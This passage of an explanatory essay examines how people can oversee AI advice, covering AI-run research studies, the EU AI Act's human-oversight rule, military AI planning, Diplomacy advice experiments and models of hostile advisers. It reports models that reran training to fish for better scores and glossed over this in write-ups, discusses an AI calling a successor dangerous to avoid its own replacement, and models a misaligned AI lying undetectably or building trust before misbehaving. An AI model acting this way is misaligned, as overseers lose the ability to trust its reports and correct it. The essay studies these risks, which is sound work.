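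### What AI-run research looks like now

In 2026 researchers published two tests of this kind, in which AI systems worked on real research questions that people had already answered. In October, Owen and Bye (2026) summarised one by the research group Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a new way of training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

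Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. But their write-ups made the results look better. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, and the best of many runs can look good by chance even when the method is useless. If a method has no effect and its scores typically vary by about 1 point from run to run, the best of 20 runs will on average be almost 2 points above the true score. The models' working notes show that they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning better saved versions of the model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all.

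Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI system based on Claude Opus 4.8 the main questions from two unpublished papers. For each, the system had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing time for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the system's two papers as they would for a leading conference and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

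The system had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but abandoned promising ideas after small, weak tests. One question was how to detect when new data differ from the data a model usually receives. After a few signals inside the model failed to reveal this, the system concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". It would be the same leap to conclude in a safety assessment that a model has no hidden objective because a few searches failed to find one.

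Kirgis and colleagues found no significant attempt to hide or misrepresent results in the finished papers. The system dropped its more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. The papers were bad because of poor judgement, which supports Bowkis and colleagues' view that AI research can go badly wrong without scheming.

The system also had an AI reviewer, which rejected every draft over about 15 rounds and made many of the objections that the human experts later raised. The system responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking its approach. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as good. The rejections are therefore only weak evidence that AI can already judge research better than it can produce it, as Leike's argument would predict.

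Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. But a repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same failings, and newer models still have trouble with judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, November 2026) reported that METR, an evaluation group, had asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

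Current AI systems are therefore not ready to decide whether a more powerful one is safe. But these studies don't show errors escaping reviewers, because the reviewers caught them. Those reviewers had unusual advantages, though. Kirgis and colleagues' experts had spent months on the same questions, and Epoch AI could read the models' working notes. Other readers often can't look so closely. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that, of 24 automated research systems, 83% came with published code but only 38% came with the random seeds or records needed to reproduce a run.

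Stronger systems will probably make fewer mistakes that reviewers can see. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models score far better than those of a year earlier. If reviewers find 80 errors this year and 10 next year, the research may have become much more reliable, or training may have removed only the errors they could recognise. Planted errors could help distinguish the two, because if reviewers also found fewer of those, the falling count would be a bad sign.

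### When the AI advises against deployment

An AI adviser might also recommend that a developer stop work on a new system. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* describes advisers that foresee an uncontrolled process in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and warn against it. A developer that has spent years on a system and seen it pass every test may find the warning implausible. The essay points out that developers would have a motive to train advisers not to give such warnings. Sycophancy could also suppress the warnings without anybody intending it, so the absence of a warning would not be good evidence of safety.

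A warning could also be wrong or self-interested. The essay cites David Manheim's argument that an AI system that builds a better one is creating its own replacement. A system trying to avoid replacement would have a reason to call its successor dangerous even if the successor were safe.

But people can often check a warning more easily than an assurance. If the adviser says that a file name gave away all ten tests, a reviewer can look at the file names and have someone rerun the tests. If it says that the tests share no flaw, the reviewer has nothing specific to check. A false warning may also delay the developer by months and cost it a great deal of money, but the developer can still deploy the system later.

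## Rules that require human approval of AI advice

Laws often deal with doubtful AI advice by requiring that a person be able to reject it. A developer could similarly require human approval of every AI-written safety assessment. Such a rule makes someone responsible for the decision, but it improves decisions only if that person can tell some of the bad advice from the good.

### What European law asks of the overseer

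The European Union's AI Act has a well-known rule of this kind, Article 14. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and others that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. In the current text, which appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the supplier has to enable overseers to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
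- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

An overseer can do all of this without understanding why a particular recommendation is right. A radiologist could meet the standard for REDMOD, the pancreatic cancer system, by interpreting each alert as a cancer risk of about 3%, even if they couldn't tell which patients had cancer.

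Article 14 requires people to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely, for example by recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. People can compare two faces themselves, so they have some basis for disagreeing with the system. The article warns about over-reliance but doesn't mention under-reliance, so it does little to stop a hospital from ignoring correct alerts.

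Human oversight has to be effective, but there is no settled way to test whether it is. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that there are no clear standards for judging whether an overseer recognises automation bias or understands a system well enough. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law's focus on suppliers neglects how a system's design and the conditions of its use cause the bias. For example, a supplier can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long a doctor has to consider an alert.

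The duty does not apply yet. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), it was due to start on August 2, 2026, for uses such as hiring and credit. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because the technical standards were late. It now starts on December 2, 2027, for those uses and on August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, in any case.

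### Approval without judgement

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the researcher Ben Green argued that requiring human oversight often leads to approval without real scrutiny. He surveyed 41 policies and compared what they required of overseers with evidence from experiments and field studies of how people use algorithms. People often failed to notice an algorithm's mistakes, and when they overruled it they were often wrong. Green concluded that most people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He also thought the policies did harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and by shifting the blame for errors to the officials overseeing the algorithms.

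Later research on AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, mostly supports him. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews evidence that users stop paying close attention to approval requests when they receive many in a row. Experienced programmers often assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Long use of automation can also weaken the skills people need to notice errors. Some of this evidence comes from users' own accounts, which are more reliable for showing that the problem exists than for estimating how common it is.

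Overseers don't always defer to the system, but their own judgement can introduce other problems. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes a study of judges in Virginia by Stevenson and Doleac. When a nonviolent offender had a low risk score, the judge saw a ticked box recommending an alternative to the usual punishment, which the judge could ignore without giving a reason. Judges gave Black defendants sentences 12% to 24% longer than those of White defendants with the same risk score. The study did not establish that introducing the score had widened this gap, but having a person decide every case did not ensure fair decisions.

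Green would instead put more of the burden on institutions. Before a government agency uses an algorithm, it would have to justify that choice and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the proposal. This could keep an agency from relying on officials to judge baffling recommendations, though it would not help officials judge them.

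### Military advice that commanders cannot follow

The AI Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes. Some officers want commanders to act on AI advice they can't understand. *Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025), an essay on the national security site War on the Rocks, begins with an example from the American Civil War. In 1863 the Union general Ulysses S. Grant planned to leave his supply line and march his army between two enemy forces to attack Vicksburg from the rear. His subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman expected a disaster but obeyed, and Vicksburg fell.

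Hill, who teaches at the US Army War College, and Blair, an Army officer, expect AI systems to produce plans that look just as reckless. They argue that an AI system can learn from millions of simulated battles without the habits and traditions that limit human strategists. The more original its plan, the harder it will be for a commander to see why it should work, as with AlphaGo's move 37. The system could offer an explanation, but nobody could be sure in the time available that it described how the system had actually arrived at the plan. A commander who insists on understanding the plan may therefore lose to an enemy who doesn't.

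Hill and Blair propose comparing several independently developed AI systems instead of relying on explanations. The commander can trust the plan more if the systems agree, and people investigate if they don't. Artillery crews already do something similar when they fire only after two separate calculations give nearly the same answer.

This would catch some errors, but systems that learned from the same simulations could share a mistake, like the ten safety tests that relied on one assumption. It could also filter out the plans Hill and Blair most want to keep. If one system finds a brilliant plan and two others each have an independent 30% chance of finding it, all three will agree only 9% of the time. Asking the other systems to evaluate the plan might work better, because recognising a good plan can be easier than inventing one.

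Vicksburg is also weak evidence for trusting an AI system. People remember Grant's gamble because it succeeded, but many other plans that experienced officers thought reckless presumably were reckless. Sherman knew Grant and trusted him, whereas an AI system might have an excellent record in simulations but almost none in war, where a real enemy will look for its weaknesses, as KataGo's opponents did.

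### Keeping a person in control of force

Commanders can have good reasons to keep the final decision even if an AI system is better at strategy. They may have information the system lacks, for example that diplomats are about to agree on a ceasefire. A plan that captures a city quickly may also kill civilians or bring another country into the war, and people have to decide whether the gain is worth it. Requiring approval at least gives someone the chance to raise these objections before anyone acts on the advice.

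Governments have endorsed human control in general terms. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons (Reuters, *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons*, 2024).

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain it. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be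 launched without a human being involved".

These two descriptions differ because a rule that covers only major operations would let an AI system order a small strike by itself. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Human involvement in a decision could mean a general studying a plan for a day or an officer pressing a button after ten seconds.

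Human control is easiest to defend for launching nuclear weapons, because wrongly refusing to launch is usually less dangerous than wrongly launching. In a fast-moving battle, refusing a recommendation can also get people killed, so a commander can't simply reject every recommendation that looks doubtful.

### What experienced players did with AI advice

Researchers can study AI advice in a strategy game, but they can't rerun a war to find out whether its commanders should have listened to an AI system. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan et al., 2024) tested advice from CICERO, an AI system that plays the board game Diplomacy at a superhuman level. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate alliances, write their moves in secret and reveal them all at once. In 12 games with 41 human players, the researchers randomly decided on each turn whether a player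 got suggested moves, suggested messages to other players, both or neither.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 suggestions | 6.3% of 1,413 suggestions |
| Experienced players | 6.4% of 2,807 suggestions | 3.4% of 2,912 suggestions |

Novices were therefore about five times as likely as experienced players to accept a suggested move. Doctors similarly often overrule accurate AI systems, but this doesn't show that the experienced players were wrong to reject the moves. CICERO sometimes recommended attacking a player whom the recipient wanted as an ally. Such a move might have been right for CICERO but wrong for someone whose plans depended on that alliance.

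Move advice was associated with slightly better results, and message advice alone with worse results. Players gained the most points when they got both. The estimated penalty for getting no advice was small, about 0.05 points per turn. Novices seemed to benefit considerably. Only one novice was eliminated in the five games where novices received both kinds of advice, although three or four players are usually eliminated.

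These results measure what happened when players saw advice, whether or not they followed it. Gu and colleagues think players could benefit even from a suggestion they rejected, perhaps because it drew their attention to a threat. About 80% of the moves novices first planned also appeared in CICERO's advice, so they would have made many of the same moves without it. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much experienced players would have gained by accepting more suggestions. They might have struggled to continue a plan they didn't understand, as chess players did after copying an engine's move.

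### When the adviser may be hostile

Players in the Diplomacy experiment could assume that CICERO's advice was meant to help them. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) asks what someone should do if an AI system might be trying to harm them. In its main example, a hospital knows that a risky treatment helps 40 of every 100 patients. The hospital gains 1 point for treating one of those 40 and loses 1 point for treating anyone else. Treating all 100 would lose 20 points, so without further information the hospital treats nobody and scores 0.

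The hospital then gives the AI system one more fact about each patient, which divides the 100 patients into groups of 40 and 60, and asks how many in each group need treatment. In the best case, everyone who needs treatment is in the group of 40, the AI system's answer reflects this, and the hospital gains 40 points.

But a misaligned AI could report that nobody in the group of 40 needs treatment and that two-thirds of the group of 60 do. Two-thirds of 60 is also 40, so the report matches the hospital's records. The hospital would treat 60 people who don't need it and lose 60 points. A doctor who had to approve each treatment could not detect the lie by checking those records.

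The hospital can protect itself by limiting how many patients the AI's answer can affect. Suppose it instead gives the AI a fact that singles out slightly fewer than 20 patients. To get the remaining 80 or so treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of them, more than 40 patients, need treatment, which contradicts the records. A misaligned AI can therefore cause at most about 20 unnecessary treatments, while an aligned one can identify about 20 patients who need help.

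The table shows the average result per 100 patients if an aligned AI produces the best case and a misaligned one the worst.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | No information | Limited information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0 | −4 | −20 |
| 60% | 0 | +4 | 0 |
| 80% | 0 | +12 | +20 |

The hospital should give the AI no information if it thinks there is less than a 50% chance that the AI is aligned, full information if the chance is above about 67%, and limited information in between. The model is extreme because its AI systems know everything and are either perfectly helpful or as harmful as they can be without getting caught. Most real systems are more likely to be mistaken than hostile. But limiting what an AI system can affect also limits the damage from honest mistakes, and it works even if nobody can judge the advice.

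### When a veto helps

Requiring approval protects people only if the overseer rejects the bad recommendations. Suppose an army can send each supply convoy along a main road or a mountain road. On 100 occasions, an AI system recommends the mountain road, although the commander thinks the main road is better. Compared with the main road, the mountain road saves one truck when the AI is right and loses four extra trucks when it is wrong.

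| What the commander does | Trucks saved if the AI is right 90 times | Trucks saved if the AI is right 70 times |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 50 | −50 |
| Rejects half at random | 25 | −25 |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 80% of the bad advice and 10% of the good | 73 | 39 |

A commander who can't tell good recommendations from bad ones should either approve them all or reject them all. Approving them all is better only if the AI is right more than 80% of the time. The more accurate AI meets that threshold, so rejecting its recommendations at random wastes trucks on average. The less accurate AI doesn't, so the commander should reject everything it recommends.

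A commander who can recognise some of the bad advice does better than either. With the more accurate AI, vetoes save trucks if the commander is more than 2.25 times as likely to reject a bad recommendation as a good one. The commander can't tell good recommendations from bad by how strange the route looks, because all 100 look wrong, but a scout's report that a bridge has collapsed will help if the AI hasn't seen the report.

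Somebody also has to find out whether the AI is right 90 times in 100 or only 70. The commander can't learn this from one convoy, but the army could test the AI on past journeys and count how often it was right. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of work systemic oversight, and distinguish it from correcting single outputs as they appear. An officer who reviews a month of convoys might protect an army better than one who approves each route.

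An AI could behave well long enough to build a good record, then misbehave when an especially valuable convoy depends on its advice. The army could limit that risk by never sending all its supplies along one road, much as the hospital limited how many patients the AI could affect.

### Asking what would reverse a recommendation

An AI system could make a veto more useful by telling the overseer what to look for. Lumbroso, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed in October 2026 that every important choice should come with "the condition under which it would have gone otherwise". For the convoy, the AI might recommend the mountain road and add that it would choose the main road if the bridge were closed. The commander could then send a scout to the bridge without comparing the two routes.

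Lumbroso would also have the AI list the options it considered, its reasons and how confident it was. An explanation alone may not help, because in one experiment he cites, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong. Later research he describes found that people judged answers better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. A reversal condition is meant to give people something similar to check.

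The AI could invent a condition that had nothing to do with its choice, so Lumbroso proposes a test. Someone who has seen only the written recommendation predicts what the AI would choose if one fact were different. They might predict it would switch to the main road if the bridge were closed, but not if the trucks were a different colour. Someone else then gives the same AI the original task with that fact changed, without showing it the earlier recommendation. If it still chooses the mountain road with the bridge closed, the stated condition may have been false, or the AI may have lacked information it had the first time.

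There is little evidence yet that this leads to better decisions. Lumbroso offers three of his own projects as illustrations and describes a public record from software he maintains. A draft in that record recommended switching off a setting by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the setting had been off by default since 2022, so Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation. The written reason gave the collaborator something to check, but they might have found the mistake without it.

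An AI system can pass the test and still give bad advice. Researchers could move one stone in the position before AlphaGo's move 37 and see whether the program still chose the same move. This would help show what the choice depended on, but not whether the move was good. If a recommendation depends on thousands of small details, no short condition will describe it well. A misaligned system could also state a true condition that it knows won't occur and leave out the fact that would make people reject the plan.

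Reversal conditions are most useful when someone can check them before acting. Suppose an AI system reports that its plan would fail if the enemy had moved its reserves north or had guessed what was coming. A general can send a drone to look for the reserves, but has no such way to check whether the enemy has guessed the plan.
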